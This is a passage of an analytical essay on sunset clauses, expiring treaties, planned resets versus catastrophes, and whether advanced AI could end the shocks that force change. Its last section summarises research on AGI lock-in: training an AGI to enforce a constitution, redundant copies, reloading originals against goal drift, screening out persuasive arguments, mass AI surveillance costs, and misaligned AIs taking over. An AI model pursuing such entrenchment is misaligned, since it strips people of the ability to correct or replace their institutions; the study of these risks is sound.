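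The dispute also shows how the executive can weaken a review by withholding information. When the court approved another year of surveillance in March, it reportedly objected to search tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the safeguards Congress had required in 2024. By law, the government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but in late October it had still published neither and was asking Congress to renew the power. Gersen's argument depends on legislators knowing more at the second vote, but in this case the executive knew the most and had a reason to withhold it from them.

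### When a whole rulebook expires

The deadlines discussed so far each applied to one law or agency, or to a bundle that legislators knew they wanted to keep. A mass expiry puts thousands of rules at risk at once, too many for anyone to read before the deadline.

In Idaho, the rules that state agencies write expire every summer unless the legislature extends them, which it normally does in a routine bill at the end of the session. In April 2019 the two chambers disagreed over how much say each should have in approving rules, and adjourned without passing the bill. The entire administrative code, 736 chapters and more than 8,200 pages covering subjects from hospital standards to hunting seasons, was due to expire on 1 July.

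Governor Brad Little could reissue rules on a temporary basis without waiting for the legislature to return in January. He and his agencies went through the code in about two months and decided which chapters to bring back. They restored most of the important ones and let many others lapse. By the end of the year, Little said that Idaho had cut or simplified 75% of its rules. That figure includes rules that were simplified but kept.

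After the lapse, officials had to justify keeping a rule, rather than removing one as before, and the governor decided whether their reasons were good enough. The legislature had been fighting over its own control of the rules, and its failure to act let the governor decide first which ones to keep.

Britain planned something similar on a larger scale. When it left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU rules in force to avoid gaps in the law. A bill introduced in September 2022 would have made most of them expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to save or replace them. The rules covered food safety, holiday pay, air passengers' rights and much of environmental law. Ministers could have ended any of these protections by letting the date pass, without a vote in Parliament.

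The government didn't know how many rules it was about to abolish. Its first public list had about 2,400, and by the following May officials had found about 4,800. Under the bill, forgotten rules would have lapsed along with the ones ministers wanted to scrap. Businesses, unions, environmental groups and many members of the House of Lords objected. Civil servants were spending their time working out which rules to keep.

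In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, reversed the default, so that any law not listed for abolition would stay in force, even if it had been forgotten. Members of Parliament could now read the list and debate particular items. The final Act abolished 587 listed pieces of legislation, about one in eight of those then identified. Many were already obsolete.

Ministers still ended up with more power. The Act let them revoke or replace many of the surviving rules until June 2026, through regulations that Parliament could reject but not amend.

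## What becomes of treaties that carry an end date?

When Britain's plan to let thousands of EU rules expire ran into trouble, ministers asked Parliament to keep the rules by default instead, and its vote bound the whole country. States have no common legislature that could keep an expiring treaty in force, so each government decides for itself whether to renew. Governments that want to keep a treaty can't outvote one that doesn't, unless all of them agreed beforehand to accept a vote.

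Unanimous renewal gets harder as the number of parties grows. If each party independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to renew, three parties would all agree about 97% of the time. The 178 states that belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 would all agree only about 17% of the time, so the treaty's drafters were sensible to let a majority decide.

A lapsed treaty may also leave no rule at all, whereas the rest of American surveillance law stayed in force when Section 702 expired. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. It ended in February 2026, and NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) notes that it was the last arms control agreement between them. They were not negotiating another that spring,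 according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*.

### Intelsat's interim agreements

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites. It wanted a single worldwide network with other countries as partners, partly to win influence in the Cold War. That August the United States and a group of mostly industrialised countries signed interim agreements creating the consortium later called Intelsat. Comsat, a private company set up under an act of Congress, managed the satellites and cast the American vote.

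That vote was 61% of the total, according to Richard Colino, a former Comsat executive, in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985). Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed some votes from other members to pass major ones.

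The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set a timetable for replacing its own terms. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties were to aim to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim terms would last until the new ones took effect, so a deadlock would have left the United States in charge.

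They accepted the timetable because they wanted a quick start. An American position paper from February 1964, in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, said that US bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the final structure in return for letting Comsat manage the system at first. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) likewise treats the promise of renegotiation as a concession made in return for fast and favourable interim terms.

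The United States had written proposals for the permanent arrangements by 3 October 1967, the date on a draft in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, fifteen months before the committee's report was due. Abbott Washburn, who became the chief American negotiator, recalls in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that his side's first chairman hoped to finish in one meeting. The talks still took 27 months. Japan and Australia drafted a compromise in 1970 that settled many of the disputes, and the conference agreed on a text in May 1971. The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. Satellite service continued because the old terms were still in force.

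The new terms capped any member's vote at 40%. Comsat kept managing the system under contract for six years, after which Intelsat's own staff took over. The Europeans won the right to set up regional satellite systems. They had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings were only recommendations. The United States had resisted this concession, but it suited the country by 1985, when American regulators had approved private satellite systems. Washburn pointed out that Intelsat had no sanctions to stop them.

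The Americans gave up control even though a deadlock would have preserved it. Washburn writes that Comsat's managers saw the change as inevitable, because membership had grown from about eleven countries to 69 when the talks began and 79 when they ended. He had reason to describe his own negotiation kindly, and he admits that Comsat's chairman took it as a loss, but his explanation is plausible. The network needed other countries to build ground stations and send their calls through it, so the Americans would have gained little by keeping control if others left.

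### The Non-Proliferation Treaty becomes permanent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to pursue disarmament, and the other parties gave up the right to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany, among others, were unwilling to renounce the weapons permanently, so the negotiators settled on a term of 25 years from the treaty's entry into force in 1970.

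A conference would then decide by majority whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. Letting the treaty lapse was not one of the options in the text, and lawyers disagreed about what would happen if no option won a majority.

Many states without nuclear weapons had doubts about making the treaty permanent. According to the Acronym Institute, they saw the regular reviews and a periodic vote on extension as their only leverage over the nuclear powers. Before the conference, South Africa sought support for an alternative, a rolling extension in successive 25-year periods, but failed to unite enough non-aligned countries behind it.

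Canada, meanwhile, was collecting signatures for a permanent extension. By the third week of the conference it had at least 90, more than half of the parties, according to the Acronym Institute. The opponents could no longer win a vote, but they could still force one and make the parties look divided. In exchange for letting the extension through without a vote, they got a stronger review every five years, a list of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East. Many parties argued afterwards that the extension depended on these promises. The nuclear powers and their allies preferred to treat each decision as separate.

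The nuclear powers gained most, since they would never again have to win a vote on renewal. Countries that feared a nuclear-armed neighbour gained too, because the neighbour's promise no longer had an end date. Governments signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. In May 2026 the five-yearly review ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The conference's president called this "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty remains in force whatever the reviews produce.

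With a single 25-year extension, the parties would have faced another decision in 2020. That decision might have pushed the nuclear powers towards disarmament or broken up the treaty at a time when they were barely cooperating. Someone who thinks the treaty has kept many countries from building the bomb could reasonably prefer not to take the risk.

### The UN Charter's missing conference

Many smaller states disliked the veto that the 1945 UN Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 offered them a chance to reopen the question. If the UN held no conference to review the Charter in its first ten years, the General Assembly had to put a proposal for one on its agenda. A majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's eleven members could then call the conference, and no permanent member could veto that decision. But any change to the Charter would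 need ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council.

In 1955 the Assembly considered the proposal and decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed, over the Soviet Union's opposition. The Assembly set up a committee to choose the time and place, but the committee kept recommending delay for more than a decade, and no review conference has ever met.

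The permanent members gained from the delay because it left the Charter unchanged. They could also have vetoed the results of any conference, so even its supporters had reason to doubt it was worth holding.

Interest in a review conference has revived. In 2023 an advisory board appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended holding one on Security Council reform. In September 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that Brazil was considering a formal proposal to call one, and a coalition of campaign groups named after Article 109 has lobbied governments since 2024. Calling a conference now ordinarily requires the votes of 129 of the 193 members and nine of the fifteen on the Council. Some campaigners argue that the 1955 decision still stands and that the UN only has to pick a date.

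A useful precedent is the UN General Assembly's 1963 vote to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. Only one permanent member voted for the change, but all five had ratified it by 1965. The amendment gave other countries more seats but did not alter the veto, which would be much harder to change.

### The treaty that simply ended

The European Coal and Steel Community put the coal and steel industries of six countries, including France and West Germany, under a common authority. Its treaty took effect in July 1952 for a fifty-year term. It expired on schedule in July 2002 and drew little attention outside the two industries.

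By the time the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002, it had little left to do. Its six founding members had also founded the European Economic Community in 1957, under a treaty with no end date, and in 1967 the two organisations began to share a single executive, the Commission. From the early 1990s the Commission prepared to bring coal and steel under the general rules, and by 1998 it had reduced the special levy on producers to zero. The Coal and Steel Community's remaining assets, about €1.6 billion, went into a fund for coal and steel research. The treaty change that transferred the money was not yet in force when the Community expired, so the governments covered the gap with a temporary decision.

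The deadline freed producers from some special rules, but otherwise only a few steelmakers benefited. In December 2002 the Commission fined a group of Italian firms about €85 million for running a cartel in reinforcing bars. A European court annulled the decision in 2007 because it relied on an article of the expired treaty, and the Commission had to start again under the general law.

### The North American trade review

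The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement replaced an earlier trade pact that had no end date. In 2017 American negotiators asked for the new one to expire after five years unless all three countries renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected, and the three compromised on a sixteen-year term starting in July 2020, with a joint review after six years. If all three confirmed at the review that they wanted to continue, the agreement would run until 2042. Otherwise they would review it every year, and it would end in July 2036 unless they agreed to extend it before then.

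Canada and Mexico wanted to renew the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to renew it in its "current form" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The agreement stays in force, and the three governments can still extend it whenever they all agree (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*, 2026).

The refusal did the United States little immediate harm, but it made long-term investments in its neighbours riskier. A parts factory in Mexico that needs twelve years of tariff-free exports to pay for itself would have been safe to build in 2021, when the treaty had fifteen years left. With ten left, building it is a bet on renewal. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) suggests that the United States could use the annual reviews to press for concessions, for example on digital trade.

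It is hard to tell how much of the pressure comes from the deadline. Talks with Canada collapsed in August, and the United States then put an extra 50% duty on some Canadian goods, including goods that qualify under the USMCA. President Trump has threatened to raise tariffs on Canadian cars and steel to 50% on 1 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026). These are more urgent worries for Canada than an expiry in 2036. Any of the three countries could also leave the agreement on six months' notice. EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reports that in early December the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said an interim deal was possible at the coming G20 summit.

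### Why Intelsat's members got a new agreement

| Treaty | If the parties could not agree | Who could best live with that | Work on a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Interim terms continued | The United States | Governments, from 1967 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Disputed | Unclear | None; states argued over the length of the extension |
| UN Charter | Charter unchanged | The five permanent members | Private drafts only |
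| Coal and Steel Community | General European rules applied | Nearly everyone | The Commission, from the early 1990s |
| USMCA | Ten more years, then expiry | The United States | None finished; talks continue |

For both Intelsat and the Charter, deadlock left the old text in force, which suited the strongest members, so the fallback alone doesn't explain the results. The United States needed the other countries to make its network worth having, whereas the permanent members of the Security Council can keep the veto without anyone's help. The Intelsat agreement also committed its members to replace it with terms that gave every party a chance to influence policy, while Article 109 guaranteed only that a proposal for a review conference would be put on the General Assembly's agenda.

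In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the options for extension mattered most. A bare majority of the parties could make the treaty permanent at its first deadline, which would remove all later deadlines. If the text had allowed only fixed extensions, the minority would have kept its leverage, but every party would still have faced the risk of a failed renewal.

Early drafting helped Intelsat's members, but it works only if the drafters can win governments' agreement. In 1958 the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published a complete revision of the UN Charter, and no government took it up. States probably also draft early when they already expect a deal, so early drafting may be partly a sign that a deal was likely rather than a cause of it.

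Canada and Mexico would be better off under Intelsat's rule, which keeps the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones. The United States would have less leverage under that rule, which is presumably why it asked for an expiry date.

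## Can a planned reset do the work of a war, a plague or a revolution?

When negotiators deadlock, the side that is comfortable with the fallback can wait, as the permanent members of the Security Council have done since 1945. A landlord can't wait out an army that burns his title deeds, or a plague that kills half his tenants and lets the rest demand better terms. Walter Scheidel argued that societies have depended on such shocks for equality, and Mancur Olson argued the same for economic growth.

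### What catastrophes are said to have done

Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that only violent events have greatly reduced inequality since people began to farm. In quiet times the rich save, inherit and use their influence to protect what they own, so inequality grows or holds steady. Four kinds of shock have reduced it. Mass war destroys capital and lets governments tax the rich heavily. Revolutionaries confiscate property. When a state collapses, its rulers lose the offices that made them rich. Plague makes workers scarce, so wages rise and rents fall.

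In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of reported income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. In England, real wages roughly doubled in the century after the Black Death.

Wars and plagues often fail to reduce inequality. Most wars have left the distribution of wealth much as it was. After the Black Death, lords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied peasants to the land, so workers there could not use their scarcity to bargain, as English workers did. The economic historian Guido Alfani found little reduction in inequality in northern Italy after the plague of 1630, although it killed perhaps a third of the people. A shock seems to reduce inequality only where the survivors are able to take advantage of it.

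Scheidel's critics also point to peaceful declines in inequality. It fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s without a war or a revolution, though Scheidel considers such declines modest and fragile. The reviewer Roberto Iacono hoped the book would prompt other scholars to study peaceful levelling. Thomas Piketty agrees that the world wars reduced wealth inequality, but he hopes that states could do the same by taxing capital, as Law & Liberty's *The Rich You Will Always Have With You* notes. It is hard to tell from the twentieth century whether war was necessary, because mass war, mass voting and steep income taxes arrived within a few decades of one another.

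Olson argues that people with a shared interest are hard to organise. A dairy farmer gains from a higher milk price whether or not he pays dues to the farmers' association, so he would rather let others pay. Associations therefore form slowly, and a country accumulates more of them the longer it stays stable. Most of them do better by taking a larger share of the economy than by helping it grow. Suppose an association's members earn 1% of national income, and it wins a rule that brings them £10 million but costs the country £500 million. Their share of the cost is only £5 million, so they still gain £5 million.

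In Bischoff's summary of the theory, as such rules pile up, regulation gets more complicated, the economy adapts more slowly to new technology and growth declines. Defeat, occupation or dictatorship destroys the associations, and growth recovers. Olson's favourite cases were West Germany and Japan, which grew quickly after losing the Second World War, while Britain, which had won, grew more slowly. Greenspun (2009), in *How Rich Countries Die*, reports from Olson's figures that the French and German economies also grew much faster per person than the American economy in the three decades from 1950.

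A simpler explanation for the postwar boom is that countries with ruined factories and skilled workers can grow fast by rebuilding and by copying richer countries, whatever has happened to their lobbies. American states are a better test of Olson's theory because they share a currency and federal laws. *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (Oates and Wallis) used data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. The younger states also tended to have larger governments, the reverse of what the theory suggests. But *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (Lane and Ersson, 1986) found support for Olson among the rich countries of the OECD. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) reviewed more than 50 works and concluded that the theory was well supported on the whole, though not by every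 test.

That count probably overstates the support, since studies of the same few countries in the same decades are not independent. Defeat may also have reorganised German interest groups more than it removed them. By 1949 West Germany's unions had regrouped into sixteen large ones, each covering whole industries. Olson thought very large groups behave better, because their members bear more of the damage the groups cause.

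### Four kinds of work

Catastrophes have made wealth more equal, broken up coalitions, replaced the people in power and reopened basic rules to change. Planned resets have done some of each, but not equally well.

Planned resets have done least about wealth. Babylonian edicts returned fields to families, but large estates kept growing. The biggest transfers by decree came from modern land reforms. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) reports that South Korea redistributed half its farmland under a reform of 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. These reforms took as much from landlords as many revolutions have, and both countries stayed relatively equal for decades. But both governments were facing communist enemies when they carried out the reforms.

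Sunset clauses are the obvious device against coalitions, but legislators usually renew the laws that well-organised groups care about. American airline regulation was an exception. For forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board set fares, decided which airlines could fly which routes, and kept new competitors off the main ones. In 1978 Congress passed a law to remove these powers in stages and abolish the board at the start of 1985, and the board closed on time. Under most sunset laws, later legislators review the agency and decide whether to keep it. Here Congress had already decided to close the board, so the airlines would have needed a new law to save it.

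Even then, the airlines kept their trade association and lobbyists. An expiry date can end a privilege, but the group that won it can still seek another, whereas an occupying army can ban the group.

Elections and term limits routinely replace officeholders. Aristotle writes in *The Athenian Constitution* that Athens's chief magistrates, the archons, at first served for life, then for ten years and finally for one. But they still came from the same rich, well-born families. Term limits in American states have a similar weakness. The political scientist John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators and found that the limits moved influence from legislatures to governors, who have their own staff and agencies. A revolution can remove a whole class from office within months, which no scheduled device has done.

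Planned resets have the best record at reopening basic rules. Michigan's convention wrote a new constitution in peacetime, and Florida's commission has repeatedly amended that state's constitution. In 1993 New Zealanders voted to replace the electoral system that had kept two parties in power for half a century, although many leading politicians in both parties wanted to keep it. Unlike Americans voting on whether to hold a convention, they could compare two fully specified systems.

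### Solon's half measure

In Athens around 600 BC, a few families held most of the land. Many poor farmers paid them a share of the crop, and anyone who fell behind could be enslaved along with his children. Aristotle writes that the people rose against the upper class and that, after a long struggle, both sides agreed to make Solon archon and let him rewrite the constitution. Plutarch's *Life of Solon* (in translation at Lexundria) describes the sturdiest of the poor banding together to free the debtors, divide up the land and change the government.

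In about 594 BC Solon cancelled debts, banned loans secured on the borrower's person and brought back Athenians whom creditors had sold abroad. He made wealth rather than birth the qualification for the highest offices and gave the poorest citizens a place in the assembly and on juries, but he refused to redistribute the land.

One ancient writer, Androtion, thought that Solon only reduced interest and changed the currency, so that 100 drachmas contained as much silver as 73 had before. Debtors would then have repaid 27% less silver, so Androtion's claim that creditors lost nothing can't be right. Most ancient writers believed that Solon cancelled the debts in full, which fits his own poems better.

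Plutarch names three friends of Solon who learned of his plan to cancel debts, borrowed large sums, bought estates and then owed nothing when the decree appeared. Solon refused to redistribute land, so they also kept the estates, which made the leak more profitable. Solon himself lost five talents he had lent.

Neither side was satisfied, because the poor had expected land and the rich had hoped to keep their claims. After four quiet years, Athens failed to elect an archon because its factions could not agree. A later archon stayed in office for more than two years until opponents drove him out. Around 560 BC Pisistratus, who led the poorer faction, wounded himself and blamed his enemies. He persuaded the assembly to give him a bodyguard and used it to seize the citadel.

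In Aristotle's account, Pisistratus drew support both from poor men who still had no land, which suggests that Solon did too little, and from creditors ruined by the debt cancellation, which suggests that he did too much. The historian Victor Ehrenberg thought the creditors' losses "did not touch the substance of their wealth" (quoted in New Arthurian Economics, *Victor Ehrenberg, From Solon to Socrates*, 2015). Aristotle and Ehrenberg may both be right if large landowners could absorb the loss and small lenders couldn't.

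Solon's reform still outlived the tyranny. Pisistratus kept most of Solon's laws, and Athenians never again enslaved fellow citizens for debt. History Weblog's *Domestic Peace Restored* (2015) describes a later Athenian oath to reject any proposal to cancel debts or divide up land. The oath must have reassured lenders, but it also ruled out a second reset.

### Rome gives way on offices before debts

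According to Roman tradition, indebted plebeians (the commoners, who supplied many of the soldiers) walked out of the city in 494 BC after the Senate refused to ease their debts. The Senate got them back by letting them elect tribunes, officials who could protect them from the magistrates. Ancient writers disagree about whether the settlement also cancelled debts, and the surviving accounts date from more than four centuries later. A law of 326 or 313 BC abolished a contract in which a borrower pledged himself as security, but courts could still make debtors work for their creditors.

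The Roman elite fought harder over the debts themselves. In 89 BC a magistrate named Asellio tried to revive an old ban on interest, and a mob, apparently of creditors, murdered him. Three years later, during a civil war, the consul Valerius Flaccus let debtors settle by paying a quarter of what they owed. Catiline promised a full cancellation in 63 BC and raised an army, which the Senate's troops destroyed. Julius Caesar later gave debtors partial relief after taking Rome by force.

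A threat doesn't guarantee a reset. The Senate gave way when its soldiers left and it had no others to send against them, but refused when it had an army that could win. The largest cuts came only after civil war had begun, too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Fear and the vote

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson built a model of reform under threat. They ask why the rich men who controlled nineteenth-century governments gave the vote to poorer men, who would then tax them. They argue that the rich feared revolution and that a promise of money would not have calmed anyone.

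In a simplified version with invented numbers, a poor household earns 10 a year. The rich can afford to give it at most another 5. After a revolution it would get 13 a year for good, since the fighting destroys part of what it seizes. The poor are organised enough to revolt only in some years, which arrive unpredictably with probability *q*. In those years the rich pay, and in the others they have no reason to. If households value next year's income at 90% of this year's, then at a moment of unrest:

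- a revolution is worth 13 × 10 = 130;
- payments during unrest only are worth 15 + 9 × (10 + 5*q*) = 105 + 45*q*;
- the vote, which lets the poor tax the rich every year, is worth 15 × 10 = 150.

The payments prevent a revolution only if *q* is above about 56%. If unrest is rarer, the poor know that the money will soon stop, so the rich have to give them the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson find, surprisingly, that a rare threat leads to a more lasting concession than a frequent one. They use this to explain why Germany, with Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got a real democracy. It may also explain why Babylonian kings granted relief by edict, which they could repeat or withhold, while Solon gave poor Athenians seats on juries, which they could use every year.

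Earl Grey, who introduced the voting reform that passed in 1832, said he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. By one set of estimates, income inequality in England and Wales fell sharply between 1871 and 1901, well before the world wars. If those estimates are right, which some historians doubt, they count against Scheidel's strongest claim.

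Politicians may also talk about revolution to win over reluctant colleagues, so later researchers looked for better measures of the threat. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which a government's own reform plans are less likely to have caused. They found strong support for the theory in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and some evidence that war also led to wider voting rights. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all passed democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany.

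Aidt and Franck examined the British reform of 1832 by constituency and found that violence affected the general election of 1831, which reformers had to win. But when members of Parliament voted on the bill, they responded to meetings, petitions and orderly demonstrations, and violence made no difference. Democratic Audit quotes the objection that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Unrest was also so common in nineteenth-century Europe that a historian can find a riot shortly before almost any reform.

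### Reforms without a threat

Acemoglu and Robinson accept women's suffrage in Britain as one large exception. They argue that it came mostly from changing values, since suffragettes bombed buildings but never threatened a revolution. Giving women the vote also did little to move money from rich to poor, so the rich had less reason to resist.

Congress deregulated airline fares in 1978 and New Zealand changed its voting system in 1993 without anyone fearing a revolution. Congress acted because economists had shown that fares were lower on routes the Civil Aeronautics Board didn't control, and politicians in both parties thought cheaper flights would win votes. New Zealand's leaders had promised a referendum and found it embarrassing to back out.

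Denmark is a harder case for the theory, because it involved land. In 1788, a year before the French Revolution, the crown began to end a rule that kept peasant men on the estates where they were born. Over the next few decades most tenant farmers bought their farms, often with state credit. No serious uprising had forced the landlords to agree. But the landlords got a good price and stayed rich, while labourers without a farm got little.

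In the peaceful cases, the losers lost little, received compensation or were too few to resist a majority. It is much harder to find a government that took a large part of a ruling class's wealth without compensation when that class faced no worse threat. Democratic governments have come closest, through inheritance and income taxes, though they introduced the steepest rates during the world wars.

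### What the catastrophes cost

A planned reset can achieve less than a catastrophe does and still be the better choice. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and the Second World War killed more than 60 million. In the Chinese revolution, the Communist Party divided up the land but then took it into collective farms, and tens of millions starved in the famine that began in 1959.

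Measures of inequality can hide this damage. If a war cuts a rich family's income from 100 to 20 and a poor family's from 10 to 8, the rich family's income falls from ten times the poor family's to two and a half times, yet both are worse off. Collapse can also destroy knowledge. When the Mycenaean palaces of Greece fell around 1200 BC, the scribes who kept their accounts disappeared too, and Greeks on the mainland had no writing for about four centuries.

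The new rulers usually entrench themselves as well. Pisistratus's sons ruled Athens after him, and Soviet officials soon had their own shops, hospitals and country houses. The old elite may also recover. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) found that Chinese people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolutionary elite now earn about 16% more than others, even though the revolution had taken their families' property. Parents had apparently passed on habits and attitudes. If the effects of even Mao's revolution faded within two generations, it seems unfair to dismiss a debt edict because farmers borrowed again.

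### If the threat disappears

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, even a rare threat of unrest can lead the rich to extend the vote, but if the threat never arises, they concede nothing. Fear of unrest could therefore fade for a long time with little visible effect on reform, and reform would stop only once unrest was no longer a realistic possibility.

Rights that people had already won might survive, but the model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. In France, a conservative assembly took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after a revolution had given all men the vote.

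Losing the threat would affect the four kinds of work differently. Legislators could still close an agency or put a new voting system to a referendum, since they have done both without such a threat. Taking wealth or power from a united ruling group would be much harder. A majority could still do it through elections, but only if the losers obeyed the result, and losers have always obeyed partly because of what the majority might do if they refused. If advanced AI let rulers do without soldiers and workers, a walkout like the plebeians' would no longer force them to bargain.

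## Could advanced AI end the shocks that used to force change?

Advanced AI might end other shocks besides walkouts. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They mostly leave open how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

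Nobody had built such an AI by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It still calls people central to the work. The nonprofit METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess was that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders can't check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Models also remain weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none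 of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How regimes used to fall

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilised governments, and suggest how AGI might weaken each of them.

| Source of instability | Past example | How AGI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
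| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI officials don't age, and new medicine might keep rulers alive |
| Social or technological change | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant power could absorb new inventions, and eventually little would be left to invent |
| Internal rebellion | Armies have launched coups or let them succeed | Loyal machines could staff the army and police |

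They use the list, which they don't claim is complete, to argue that past turmoil is weak evidence about a world with AGI, because the causes of that turmoil might be gone.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, while the few who die in office lead the most stable regimes.

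The table omits plague, but the researchers discuss it among natural disasters. Machines can't catch a disease, so a pandemic wouldn't stop an institution that ran on them. Survivors might also gain much less, because a landlord with machines would not run short of workers. A plague as deadly as past ones could then leave the distribution of wealth largely unchanged.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

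The philosopher William MacAskill describes how lock-in might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that after AGI arrives, one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country, or all military and police machines might obey the constitution and bring unclear cases to the AGI. They would also stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties.
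3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that AIs which have since learned and changed still have the same goal.

The third step is the easiest. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and a machine compares the copies annually and restores the majority reading. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five, about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so they need to be stored far apart, unlike the Mesopotamian moneylender's single tablet, kept under one house.

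The fourth step deals with cases that the constitution's drafters didn't foresee. Judges today have to work out how an old text applies to later inventions. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant.

But the original would have to learn about the new world before it could judge it, and learning might change its goals. People's values seem to be hard to separate from the rest of what they know, and an AGI's might be too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies from the same saved state and giving each the facts and arguments in a different order. If their verdicts differ, something irrelevant has swayed them. Copies that know less could also inspect the reasoning of those that know more, and flag it if it broke a rule they never wanted broken.

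Majority votes among identical copies of an AI remove random errors, but the same argument may mislead every copy. The researchers reply that a cautious institution could refuse to hear the argument. Simple AIs could learn to recognise it and keep it away from the others. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy, and even technology, so that no unfamiliar question arose. A regime could then hold incoherent beliefs for ever, provided nobody was allowed to examine them.

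They consider their claims about storing goals and fending off attackers solid. They are less sure that an AGI's goals would stay fixed, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Still, they think an institution could probably eliminate drift in practice.

### What would have to be true

The first condition, apart from AGI itself, is alignment, the ability to give an AI the goals its engineers intend. Nobody knew how to do this reliably when *AGI and Lock-in* appeared. The problem would be easier for a regime that wanted only stability, because human-level AI would be enough, and the regime could ban competing AIs and spend heavily on testing its own. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely that misaligned AIs would end up ruling the world than that ordinary politics would continue if alignment fails.

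A regime must also be safe from rivals. The surest way is to have none, but it would still have to stop its own population from creating one. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, by the researchers' estimate, so having an AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. If the price of computing fell sixfold every decade, the slowest historical rate the researchers cite, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion after twenty years. They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone constantly, because it would mainly have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from escaping into space.

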